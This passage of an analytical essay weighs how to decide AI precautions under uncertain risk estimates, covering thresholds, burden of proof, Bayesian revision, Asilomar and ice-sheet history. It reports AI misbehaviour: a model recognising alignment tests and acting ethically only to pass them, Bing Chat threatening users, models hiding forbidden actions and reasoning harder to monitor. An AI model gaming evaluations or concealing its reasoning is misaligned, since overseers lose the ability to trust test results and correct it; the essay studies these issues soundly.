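An expert who ticked "under 50%" could have had any row of this table in mind, so the company cannot use the answer to decide whether to delay. A 50% cut-off would be right only if the precaution prevented a loss exactly twice its cost, and most precautions against catastrophe would prevent losses more than twice their cost.

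A rough estimate can be enough to act on. If experts put the probability somewhere between 1% and 30%, the whole range is above the 0.4% threshold for delay, so the company should delay and doesn't need to settle on a single number. If their range is 0.1% to 3%, it includes the threshold, and the company has a reason to look for better evidence.

The share of harm prevented, r, matters as much as the probability, although people seem to discuss it less. If several competitors already offer similar models, holding one back may prevent only 5% of the harm, which raises the threshold from 0.4% to 4%. In the biosecurity forecast described earlier, where a new AI ability raised the yearly risk from 0.3% to 1.5%, restricting AI could remove at most the extra 1.2 percentage points. A precaution that would make the harm more likely is not justified at any probability.

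### Whether anyone can supply the probability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not use estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They start from the principle that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For example, an official who restricts the open release of AI models burdens the people who would have used them, and owes them an explanation of any probability behind the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to explain such a probability.

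An insurer estimates the chance of a car accident from the records of similar drivers. This inductive method requires a reference class, a set of past events that resemble the one in question. The choice of class always involves some judgement, but for car insurance it may change the estimate by only 20% or so. For extinction from AI, people have suggested classes such as the extinctions of animal species and the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor think that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

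The deductive way to estimate a risk is to calculate it from a theory, as scientists do for asteroids. They extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. This works because an asteroid impact is a purely physical process. The nearest equivalents for AI are estimates of how much computing power it would take to match the human brain. These estimates rest on much shakier assumptions and do not address loss of control.

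Subjective probability is a forecaster's personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. Forecasters who cannot explain an estimate might point to a good track record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records cannot reveal skill at judging rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything they forecast. One reports it faithfully, while the other never gives a figure below 1% and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000.

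The two forecasters differ on only 1% of questions, and usually by very little. If the cautious forecaster never gives a probability below ε, the average gap between their scores is of the order of ε² under one common scoring rule and ε³ under another. The number of forecasts needed to detect the gap therefore grows as 1/ε⁴ or 1/ε⁶. If ε is 1%, detecting the gap takes about a hundred million forecasts under the first rule and a trillion under the second.

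Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high, since people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to go into AI research. They acknowledge reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but set these aside. In their view, people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify their numbers.

This is a strong case against treating 3% or 0.38% as a measurement and calculating from it whether to halt AI development, but a weaker case for doing nothing. A government that turns down a precaution with a threshold of 0.4% is acting as if the probability were lower than that, and it has no better grounds for its figure. One reader of the essay asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be so unsure about the risk yet say that restricting AI development would probably increase it. They could reply that liberty should be the default when nobody knows, but that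 is a claim about who should bear the burden of uncertainty.

Their conclusion is also narrower than it may sound. They accept forecasts of more ordinary milestones, such as AI's economic effects, and say estimates of existential risk may be useful to companies and other private decision-makers. So a developer cannot cite them as a reason to ignore its own experts.

In *David Thorstad*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, Pierson and Gibert interview a philosopher who wants stricter standards of evidence for claims about existential risk in general. Thorstad thinks of any forecast as a mixture of truth, random noise and the biases of the forecaster's community. When a subject is very hard to predict and the forecasters mostly talk to each other, nearly all of the forecast may be noise and bias, and the right response would be to ignore it almost completely. He expects people to take such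 forecasts seriously anyway, so he prefers not to make them.

Thorstad also objects to what he calls regression to the inscrutable. When researchers looked closely at asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear war, they found that none was likely to cause extinction. Thorstad thinks they should have lowered their estimate of the total risk. Instead, he says, they moved their concern to future AI and engineered pandemics, where there is too little evidence to prove anybody wrong. This criticism is fair if someone began by assuming that the total risk was high, but it has less force against people with a separate reason to worry about AI, such as evidence that models already evade safeguards.

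Pierson and Gibert put it to him that some extraordinary claims are true, and that finding them matters a great deal. Thorstad replied that the question is how often people would recognise a needle in the haystack and how often they would mistake hay for a needle. Some invented numbers show what follows from this. Suppose that one in 1,000 alarming claims is true, and that reviewers accept 90% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones. Of the claims they accept, only about 1.8% will be true:

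(0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.018

Thorstad would be right that nearly all the accepted warnings were false. But 1.8% is still more than four times the 0.4% threshold, so the precaution in the earlier example would be worth taking each time. One that cost five times as much would not be worth taking. Stricter standards of evidence therefore make most sense for expensive precautions. Thorstad thinks some precautions are more expensive than they look, because money spent on speculative risks could have prevented deaths from malaria, and because campaigns about extinction provoked a backlash that made it harder to regulate present harms such as deepfake pornography.

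### What waiting for evidence costs

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the risks of advanced AI, and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) responds that a high standard of evidence can prevent governments from ever getting the evidence they need.

Part of their argument is that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others, and an unprecedented disaster leaves no evidence until it happens. Companies also have a reason to avoid creating evidence, since lawyers commonly advise them not to write down dangers in case the record is later used against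 them in court.

Casper and colleagues also describe how the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries called for more research in order to delay regulation. In 1965 a doctor told the US Congress not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it doesn't show that the warnings about AI are true. Smoking and climate change are famous examples because the warnings turned out to be right, and a fair sample would also include the false alarms that worry Thorstad.

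Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation limits how they do it and often requires them to disclose information, like a rule requiring nutrition labels. The paper accepts that scientific uncertainty can justify postponing substantive rules, but argues for introducing process rules sooner because they produce the missing evidence. It lists 15 such measures, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

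Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and many of these measures seem to qualify. The two sides disagree much more about halting development than about keeping records of it.

Cotra, the METR researcher who thought Anthropic had crossed its acceleration threshold, has a different argument against waiting. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she compares science to a court that excludes rumours about the defendant even when they are informative. Science has strict rules about what counts as evidence, so scientists accept many true claims only long after a few individuals have worked them out. In 1896 the chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated how much human emissions of carbon dioxide would warm the planet. Cotra reckons it took about 80 more years for anything like a scientific consensus to form.

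Cotra does not want governments to abandon these rules. She disagrees strongly with Narayanan and Kapoor about the danger, but was more sympathetic to their essay than most people who share her concerns. She thinks that if policy depended less on established science, the result would more likely be vaccine bans than well-designed AI regulation. But she also sees a serious chance that such caution will be fatal with AI, because the technology changes faster than researchers can study it. She hopes scientists can agree about AI much faster than they did about the climate, since each new model gives them more to test.

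Her comparison with courts also suggests how to act before experts agree. Courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict, but the police need much less to open an investigation. Similarly, a claim about AI danger can justify an inspection even if it is too speculative for a textbook.

### How doubt limits a reassuring argument

Doubt about an expert's reasoning might seem to be a reason for taking a warning less seriously. It also weakens reassurance, and when someone claims that a risk is tiny, it weakens the reassurance a great deal. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability is only the probability of a catastrophe if the calculation is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

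P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety argument puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million. There is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and if it is, the chance of catastrophe is 1%. The total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

or about one in ten thousand, which is a hundred times the original figure. As with the safety case considered earlier, nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility of a flaw. One can reduce it by finding the flaws or by adding an independent argument for the same conclusion.

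This severely limits what a safety case can show. The target in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues was a yearly chance of disaster below one in ten million. If disaster would have a 1% yearly chance when the argument is flawed, then meeting the target requires the chance of a flaw to be below one in 100,000, and no argument about AI is anywhere near that reliable.

Even careful people make mistakes far more often than that. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all papers received the scrutiny that those in top journals do. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get roughly 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. A risk estimate can also fail because the background theory is wrong or because the model leaves out something important. The chance that it is sound is therefore a product,

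P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

where T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model is adequate and C that the calculations are correct. For AI danger, even perfect arithmetic would leave the first two factors well below 1.

The Large Hadron Collider is an extreme example. Some people feared that it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if the chance of an error in his reasoning were only one in a billion, that chance would be 10³¹ times as large as his figure. The collider was not necessarily dangerous, because the Earth might well be safe even if his argument were wrong. But his confidence should have depended on how likely the Earth was to be safe in that case, which the 10⁻⁴⁰ figure does not measure.

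Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about an extremely low risk estimate should raise it, because almost any alternative is higher. The same reasoning lowers extremely high estimates. For example, an argument might give a 99% chance that AI will cause extinction. If there is an even chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk is 5% if it is, the overall risk is 52%.

The correction also matters only when the stakes are high enough. A risk of one in ten thousand is well below the 0.4% threshold in the earlier example, so the company could release its model without the delay. If the loss were 50,000 units instead of 500, the threshold would be 0.004%, or one in 25,000. The company would then have to delay because of its doubts about the argument, although it could have gone ahead under the original estimate of one in a million.

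### Choosing a rule

A company that compares p × r × L with C is maximising expected value. This shows which number would have to change to reverse the decision, but it gives strange results when someone makes the loss almost unlimited, for example by counting everyone who might ever live. Nearly any precaution then seems worthwhile at nearly any probability. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. They are, but this answers the objection only if the claims deserve some credit, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny.

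Price's precautionary principle is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be before people should take it seriously. He illustrates it with the space shuttle *Challenger*. On the day before the launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied seals for the booster rockets, warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. They lacked the statistics to prove it. A NASA manager asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, the seals failed and seven people died. The engineers' judgement was good enough to act on because waiting for warmer weather would have done little harm compared with losing the crew.

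Precaution is a poor guide when both options might lead to disaster. Banning a model could delay a treatment for a deadly disease, or leave the field to less careful developers. A rule against every action that might do serious harm would then forbid both the ban and the release. Price's principle avoids this problem because it only requires people to take a risk seriously, but that also means it doesn't determine what they should do.

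A third approach is to decide who bears the burden of proof. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, contrast two views. Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, so he wants tests that would persuade them beyond doubt, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with the model's help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide affirmative evidence that a model is safe.

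Whether the novice laboratory trial would have justified restricting the models depends on who had the burden of proof. The trial found no significant benefit from AI on the core tasks, so a government that had to prove danger would have had no case for restrictions. But a developer that had to prove safety would also have failed, because the trial did not rule out a substantial benefit.

There is a good case for making developers prove that a model is safe, because they have the best access to the evidence and profit from the release. However, the UK's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe, so a strict requirement for proof would amount to a ban on advanced models. Some people would welcome that, but they should argue for it as a ban. A milder rule would require stronger proof when the possible loss is greater, and much less proof when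 the developer can withdraw the model.

Steps that a developer can reverse are often the best choice when the evidence is weak, particularly if they also provide information. Suppose experts think there is a 90% chance that a model's risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 3%. The average is 0.39%, just under the threshold of 0.4%, so a company that had to decide at once would release the model without the precaution and accept an expected loss of 1.95 units. If a perfect test could first show which risk was the true one, the company would take the precaution only when the risk was 3%. Its expected loss would fall to

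0.9 × (0.001 × 500) + 0.1 × (1 + 0.5 × 0.03 × 500) = 1.30

The test would therefore be worth up to 0.65 units, or nearly two-thirds of the cost of the precaution. Real tests are imperfect, so they are worth less. A test is worth nothing if the company would do the same whatever the result. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), which reports on workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office, similarly proposes judging an evaluation by how much it reveals about the risk. For example, a test should be able to detect meaningful changes in a model's performance and measure abilities that matter to a realistic route to harm.

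A limited release to a few thousand users is one way to get such information, provided that the feared harm would start small. A company can shut down a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one that people have downloaded, or undo a catastrophe that happens during the trial. Steps that are harder to reverse should therefore require stronger evidence of safety.

### What experts want from thresholds

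In the autumn of 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts about rules of this kind (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). The 166 respondents, out of 379 people invited, came from universities, governments, companies and civil society. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
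| A company should examine a system further if it exceeds a risk threshold | 1.49 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay within thresholds | 1.44 |
| A lack of reliable ways to estimate risk makes risk thresholds hard to use | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about deployment | 1.22 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment | 0.00 |
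| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

On average, respondents wanted risk estimates to influence decisions but were neutral about strict rules that would let the estimates settle a decision automatically. Schuett and colleagues attribute this neutrality mainly to the unreliability of the estimates. Respondents showed stronger support for red lines, which are abilities that would be unacceptable whatever the safeguards. They gave an average rating of 1.27 to the statement that a company should pause development and deployment if a model crosses one.

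They also leaned towards caution when costs and benefits are close. For risks that are neither clearly acceptable nor clearly unacceptable, they supported (0.90) requiring additional safeguards unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Other safety-critical industries use this principle, which is stricter than the simple rule. If "grossly disproportionate" meant three times the benefit, the threshold in the example would fall from 0.4% to about 0.13%.

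People in the private sector were less keen on oversight. They gave an average score of 0.5 to the statement that companies should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold, while everyone else gave it 1.33. The survey provides little evidence on whether thresholds are a good idea, because it didn't include that question and only 116 people completed it.

### Which disputes are about facts

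It helps to ask whether two people would still disagree if they accepted the same probabilities. Suppose both think a harm has a 1% chance of occurring and that a precaution would prevent half of it. One considers the harm 50 times as bad as taking the precaution, so she opposes the precaution because she would support it only if the chance of harm were above 4%. The other considers the harm 5,000 times as bad, so his threshold is 0.04% and he supports the precaution. No test of the model could resolve their disagreement, because it is about how bad each kind of error would be.

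Many of the other disputes are factual, so evidence could in principle settle them, even if nobody can yet. They include how likely a model is to contribute to a disaster, how much of the harm a delay would prevent, whether restrictions would increase the risk by favouring careless developers, and how often experts mistake false alarms for true ones.

The dispute over the burden of proof is partly about facts, because it depends on how often regulators would wrongly ban a safe model or permit a dangerous one. It is also partly about values, because it depends on which mistake is worse and whether a state may limit people's freedom on the basis of a contested forecast. Thorstad's disagreement with the people he criticises is harder to classify. He says it is entirely about priors, meaning how plausible each side found the claims before looking at the evidence. Strong enough evidence would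 lead the two sides to agree, but he says both accept that there is little of it so far.

Experts on AI have no special authority over how much risk other people should bear. They should estimate the probability of harm and the share of it that a precaution would prevent, while somebody accountable to the public decides how the losses compare. The separation can never be complete, because experts will always have to classify doubtful cases, but they can record how they did so. At the leading AI companies, senior staff usually decide both together. When they call a risk acceptable, outsiders often cannot tell whether they think harm is unlikely or are more willing to risk it.

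## How should judgements be revised as theory improves?

When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers partly suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The 0% score accurately recorded the model's behaviour in the tests, but it was weaker evidence than it had seemed of how the model would behave elsewhere.

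### New evidence, new theory and new concepts

Revision is simplest when new evidence arrives and the theory that connects it to danger stays the same. Suppose experts see a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. They have a test on which safe models always look harmless and dangerous models look harmless 10% of the time. If the model looks harmless, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.024, or 2.4%.

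Now suppose there is also a 30% chance that the test does not track ability at all, in which case every model looks harmless. A dangerous model would then look harmless with probability 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.37, so the same result lowers the chance of danger only to

0.2 × 0.37 / (0.2 × 0.37 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.085, or 8.5%.

Repeating the test hardly helps, because if it doesn't track ability, it fails in the same way every time:

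| Harmless results in a row | Chance of danger if the test certainly tracks ability | Chance of danger if there is a 30% doubt about the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 2.4% | 8.5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 0.02% | 7.0% |

The chance of danger in the last column never falls below about 7%, however often the evaluators repeat the test. A new theory could change it much more, without another run of the model. If researchers established that the test tracks ability, the chance of danger after one harmless result would fall from 8.5% to 2.4%, and if they established that it does not, the chance would return to 20%.

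Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of AI models, have revised their basic picture of a neural network more than once. They had hoped each artificial neuron would stand for one concept, but found some that responded to unrelated things, such as a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with fewer neurons than concepts stores unrelated concepts in overlapping groups of neurons. Researchers built tools to map these groups, but *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams got different maps of the same model, and that the maps were generally no better than simpler methods for tasks such as lie detection.

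In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that researchers, including himself, had misread the standard evidence for superposition. He blamed the confusing neurons in the older image model on flaws in its architecture and on weak research tools. In a model with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, he found that 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this a solid contribution that is overstated in some ways, and doesn't think it means interpretability will soon be solved. If Cammarata is right, the cat-and-car neuron still exists but is no longer good evidence that networks store concepts arbitrarily.

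Sometimes people instead find they need a new concept because they were asking the wrong question. Suppose the experts decide that "dangerous" covers two separate possibilities, and divide their 20% into a 5% chance that the model would help a novice make a weapon and a 15% chance that it would do serious harm on its own. If the test works but measures only help for novices, a harmless result lowers the total to about 16%, not 2.4%. The experts could not have arrived at this distinction through Bayesian arithmetic. After making it, they need to go back to the original records, because an earlier verdict of "safe" may have covered only one of the two dangers.

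### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to move genes between species, and some feared they might create a dangerous microbe. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes how a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists around the world in 1974 to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975, about 150 people from 15 countries met at Asilomar in California to decide how to proceed.

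Participants in the Asilomar conference had very little evidence about the risks of recombinant DNA. The conference's official summary, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), admitted that estimating these risks would be "difficult and intuitive at first". It sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk, and matched each level with precautions. Minimal-risk work needed little more than laboratory coats and a ban on eating, while high-risk work needed air locks, showers and microbes that could grow only in the laboratory. It deferred a few experiments, including cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. The statement called its ratings "interim assignments" that would need revising up or down with experience.

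*Trust in Science* quotes a participant, Philippe Kourilsky, who asked how anyone could discover the real hazards without doing experiments that carried at least a small risk. Containment let biologists take that risk behind barriers, and they could add a biological barrier by using bacteria that survive poorly outside the laboratory.

In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded. A year later, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that *E. coli* K-12, the standard laboratory strain, was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Yet the NIH did not issue its first major revision until December 1978, about 30 months after the original rules.

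The revision lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted some. It also let anyone propose further changes, which the NIH published at least 30 days before its advisory committee met to discuss them in public. From then on the NIH changed the rules about every three months. In January 1980 it relaxed physical containment for some experiments with K-12, which scientists used in about 80% of all studies, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

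Correction was possible largely because most of the research continued. Thousands of laboratories soon gained experience with the technique, and because so many used the same strain, what one group learned applied to others. The Asilomar statement had also given priority to studying the hazards and noted that molecular biologists would need help from people who knew how bacteria survive in the wild.

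The large relaxation of the rules in 1978 rested mainly on experts' interpretation of what was already known, because the NIH did not publish its plan for a programme of risk-assessment experiments until 1979. The programme's experiments supported later changes. In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the ethicist LeRoy Walters suggests that the main problem with the 1976 rules was the lack of a clear process for revising them, rather than their strictness. This made proposals for change look like attempts to break the rules. Fredrickson adds that the restrictions agreed at Asilomar made it harder to find out what the risks were.

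By 1983, Talbot could write that scientists had made millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated hazard. Nobody knew this in 1975, so it doesn't show that the biologists were wrong to worry then, and Walters estimates that the precautions delayed research by two or three years at most. The history is little guide to how the NIH would have handled bad news, because it is much harder to tighten rules once thousands of laboratories depend on a technique than to loosen them for grateful scientists. Talbot, Fredrickson and Walters also all helped to run the system they describe, so they may judge it kindly.

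### Ice sheets

Better theory at times made scientists less certain about ice sheets. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer warned that global warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet, much of which rests on rock below sea level. Later models suggested that the ice would respond slowly. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, considered a major loss of ice from West Antarctica very unlikely this century.

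The following year, a large part of the Larsen B ice shelf in Antarctica broke up within weeks. The shelf was already floating, so its loss hardly raised sea level, but the glaciers behind it then flowed several times as fast. Ice-sheet models at the time could not reproduce changes like this.

In 2007 the IPCC projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s, compared with 9 to 88 cm by 2100 in its 2001 report. The 2007 range left out future rapid changes in ice flow, which scientists did not understand well enough to estimate. The IPCC stated this omission, but anyone who looked only at the numbers would have missed it and could have mistaken the narrower range for progress.

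Scientists then developed theories of how the ice could retreat quickly. In 2016 Robert DeConto and David Pollard modelled tall ice cliffs that collapse under their own weight, and found that Antarctica alone could add more than a metre to sea level by 2100 if emissions stayed high. The ice-sheet experts in the 2018 study mentioned earlier were less certain than experts had been five years before. Their combined median estimate was that the ice sheets would add 51 cm by 2100 with 5°C of warming, but they saw a 5% chance of more than 178 cm. In 2021 the IPCC said it could not rule out a total rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 under very high emissions.

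Learning more can widen a range of estimates, as a simplified example shows. Suppose scientists expect ice to add 10 cm to sea level, with a standard deviation of 5 cm. They then discover a mechanism that has a 20% chance of operating and would add another 100 cm. Their average estimate rises to 30 cm and the standard deviation to about 40 cm. The old range was narrow only because it left the mechanism out.

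The IPCC could correct itself because satellites kept measuring the ice, competing groups modelled the same glaciers, and new assessments came out every few years whether or not anyone had raised an alarm. Nobody can yet check its sea-level projections for 2100, but later research weakened the case for cliff collapse, so the widest ranges may prove too wide. They could still have been reasonable, just as it can be reasonable to search a building after a bomb threat even if there turns out to be no bomb.

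The discovery that models can recognise when they are being tested was an advance in AI assessment, but it made test results less reassuring. A company that rewards its assessors for giving narrow uncertainty ranges would discourage them from reporting such discoveries.

### Rules for revising a judgement

Two cases suggest several general rules but cannot prove them, and each rule has limits. One is that experts should record their reasons and assumptions as well as their verdict. The Asilomar conference set strict precautions for DNA from warm-blooded animals because it might contain hidden viruses that could infect people. Because the participants recorded that reason, they could also specify that the precautions could be relaxed once researchers had fully characterised the DNA. Later scientists would have had no such guidance from a rating of "moderate risk" alone. But people can record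 only the assumptions they notice, so nobody in 2001 could have listed a mechanism of ice loss that they had not thought of.

Experts should also state in advance what would change their verdict. In the earlier example with a test that certainly works, there is an 82% chance that the model looks harmless, which lowers the chance of danger to 2.4%. There is an 18% chance that it looks harmful, which raises the chance of danger to 100%, because safe models never look harmful on this test. The average is the original figure:

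0.82 × 2.4% + 0.18 × 100% ≈ 20%

If a harmless test result would lower a company's estimate of danger, a harmful result has to raise it. A company that would welcome the first but dismiss the second as a quirk of the test is not using the test as evidence. Advance commitments about how to interpret results can be too rigid, though. If Anthropic had promised to treat a misalignment rate of 0% as proof of safety, it should have broken the promise. The commitment would still have been useful, because Anthropic would have had to explain publicly why it changed its mind.

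A verdict should have an expiry date, which the NIH's 1976 DNA rules lacked. A verdict on an AI model should also expire early if the developer gives the model new tools or permissions, or if someone finds a better way to draw out its abilities. Once a verdict expires, stricter safeguards should apply until someone completes the review, because the date is only a reminder if the model stays in use as before. Reviews can also be too frequent. The NIH could revise its rules every three months because so many laboratories were producing evidence, but a monthly review without new evidence would mostly create paperwork.

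Experts should score whichever of their judgements they can. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) contains a public archive of the company's former safety goals. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of becoming, by 1 January 2027, at least as good at finding ways round its safeguards as all the participants in its bug bounty programme together. It had "moderate confidence" of success, and later reported that it had completed the goal on 6 October. This is better than an unrecorded promise, but Anthropic judged its own success, and nobody can calculate how well calibrated it was because "moderate confidence" might mean 55% or 85%.

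A measure should take precedence over expert judgement only after it has proved reliable, as the thermoscope did. A test of AI danger would need to agree with experts on the clearest cases and then predict new results correctly. A measure can also become unreliable, as Anthropic's alignment tests did when a model recognised them. Even the corrected figure of 8% did not deserve much trust, because the researchers had only partly removed the problem.

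### Norms for a whole field

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposes making practices like these standard across the field. Under the proposed code's eight principles, researchers would release their materials or explain what they are withholding, report failures, match the strength of each claim to its evidence, and keep their data and models available in documented versions. They would also arrange independent checks, have people try to break their results, list what remains uncertain, and tell decision-makers when to rely on a claim and what should lead them to reconsider it.

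The requirements become stricter as the stakes rise. Someone exploring an early idea would mainly have to label conjectures, disclose conflicts of interest and list uncertainties, while a claim used to justify releasing a model would have to meet all eight principles. When researchers withhold something because it could help people do harm, a committee would record the reasons and set a date or condition for reconsidering. The redactions in METR's November report on Anthropic would then at least have had a set date or condition for review.

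In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external adversarial study of its main claim. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0% to 27.8%, so such citations could still be fairly common in the field. Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations in some depth, but only one met the standard for transparency. Navaie coded all the papers alone, and a larger study with a second coder is under way.

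The measure of verification also seems too strict in excluding later replications. Other teams usually replicate a result after its publication, so the original paper could not cite their work. Counting these replications might give a higher figure. The article's separate audit of eight influential papers is a little more encouraging than its text suggests. The text describes independent verification scores as near zero in every group, but the table gives partial credit to three of the four groups. Structured accounting of uncertainty did score zero in all four.

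Navaie presents the code as an untested proposal and recognises that a company adopting it alone would bear costs that its competitors avoid. Conferences could reduce this disadvantage by requiring the checks for publication, and funders could spend 5% to 10% of their safety-research budgets on attempts to refute important claims. Funding these attempts seems particularly useful, because few researchers can build a career on checking other people's results.

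### Clinging to a verdict and moving the threshold

People can cling to a first verdict without ignoring any evidence. Suppose a company initially puts the chance that its model is dangerous at 20% and will act if its estimate passes 50%. Three independent warning signs then appear over several months, each three times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. Any one alone raises the estimate to 43%, and all three together raise it to 87%. If the company examines each warning separately, finds that it falls short of 50% and returns to its original 20%, it will never act. Reviewers should therefore start from the latest estimate and periodically look at all the evidence together.

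The opposite danger is moving a threshold just when a model reaches it. Experience may show that the old threshold was too cautious, as it did with recombinant DNA, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for changing the warning level on its virus-protocol test. But if companies reconsider thresholds only when models reach them, errors will accumulate towards looser thresholds. If reviewers wrongly relaxed a threshold one time in five, the chance of at least one mistake in ten reviews would be about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

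Navaie cites the sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea of the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept warning signs because nothing has gone wrong yet. The relaxation of the DNA rules could look similar, but the experts at Falmouth had reasons to believe that K-12 could not become a pathogen, while the managers who launched *Challenger* relied partly on earlier flights that had survived damage to the seals. A company that wants to relax a threshold should be able to explain why the danger is smaller than it thought, and an uneventful record is rarely enough.

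Some precautions would make a self-serving change easier to detect. The company could report its verdict under both the old and the new threshold, and keep the old safeguards until someone with no stake in the release has approved the change. It could also propose changes before it knows the next model's results. The NIH procedure included some of these precautions, since outsiders could read and criticise each proposal before the committee voted.

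### If the theory does not arrive in time

On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how neural networks work and focusing more on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A year earlier, Nanda and colleagues had described a similar change in Google DeepMind's team, from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems.

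Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Evaluators have relied on reading models' written reasoning, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also carried out cyberattacks on real systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and people need to find out why.

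People have acted without a full theory before. *The Beauty of Something Grown* points out that people used steam engines long before they understood how they worked, and that efforts to understand them led to thermodynamics. But engineers could learn from boiler explosions, and nobody can plan to learn from an AI catastrophe the same way.

A partial theory can still be very useful if it addresses the assumption that matters most. In the earlier example, one harmless result left an 8.5% chance of danger. If a dangerous model never looked harmless when the test tracked ability, that chance would fall only to 7.0%. Keeping the same test but reducing the chance that it doesn't track ability from 30% to 10% would lower the chance of danger to 4.5%. If time is short, researchers may therefore do more good by learning when tests fail than by refining them or trying to explain everything about a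 model. Researchers working on Sonnet 4.5 did this without fully explaining how the model worked.

It is risky for every team to make the same choice. Practical tools may fail on new kinds of model in ways that only a deeper theory could predict, and if Cammarata is even partly right, a fuller understanding may be closer than the teams assumed when they changed course. It would be sensible for some groups to continue the long-term work. Paul Christiano leads one such group, the Alignment Research Center, which is developing a theoretical backup plan in case today's methods fail completely (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

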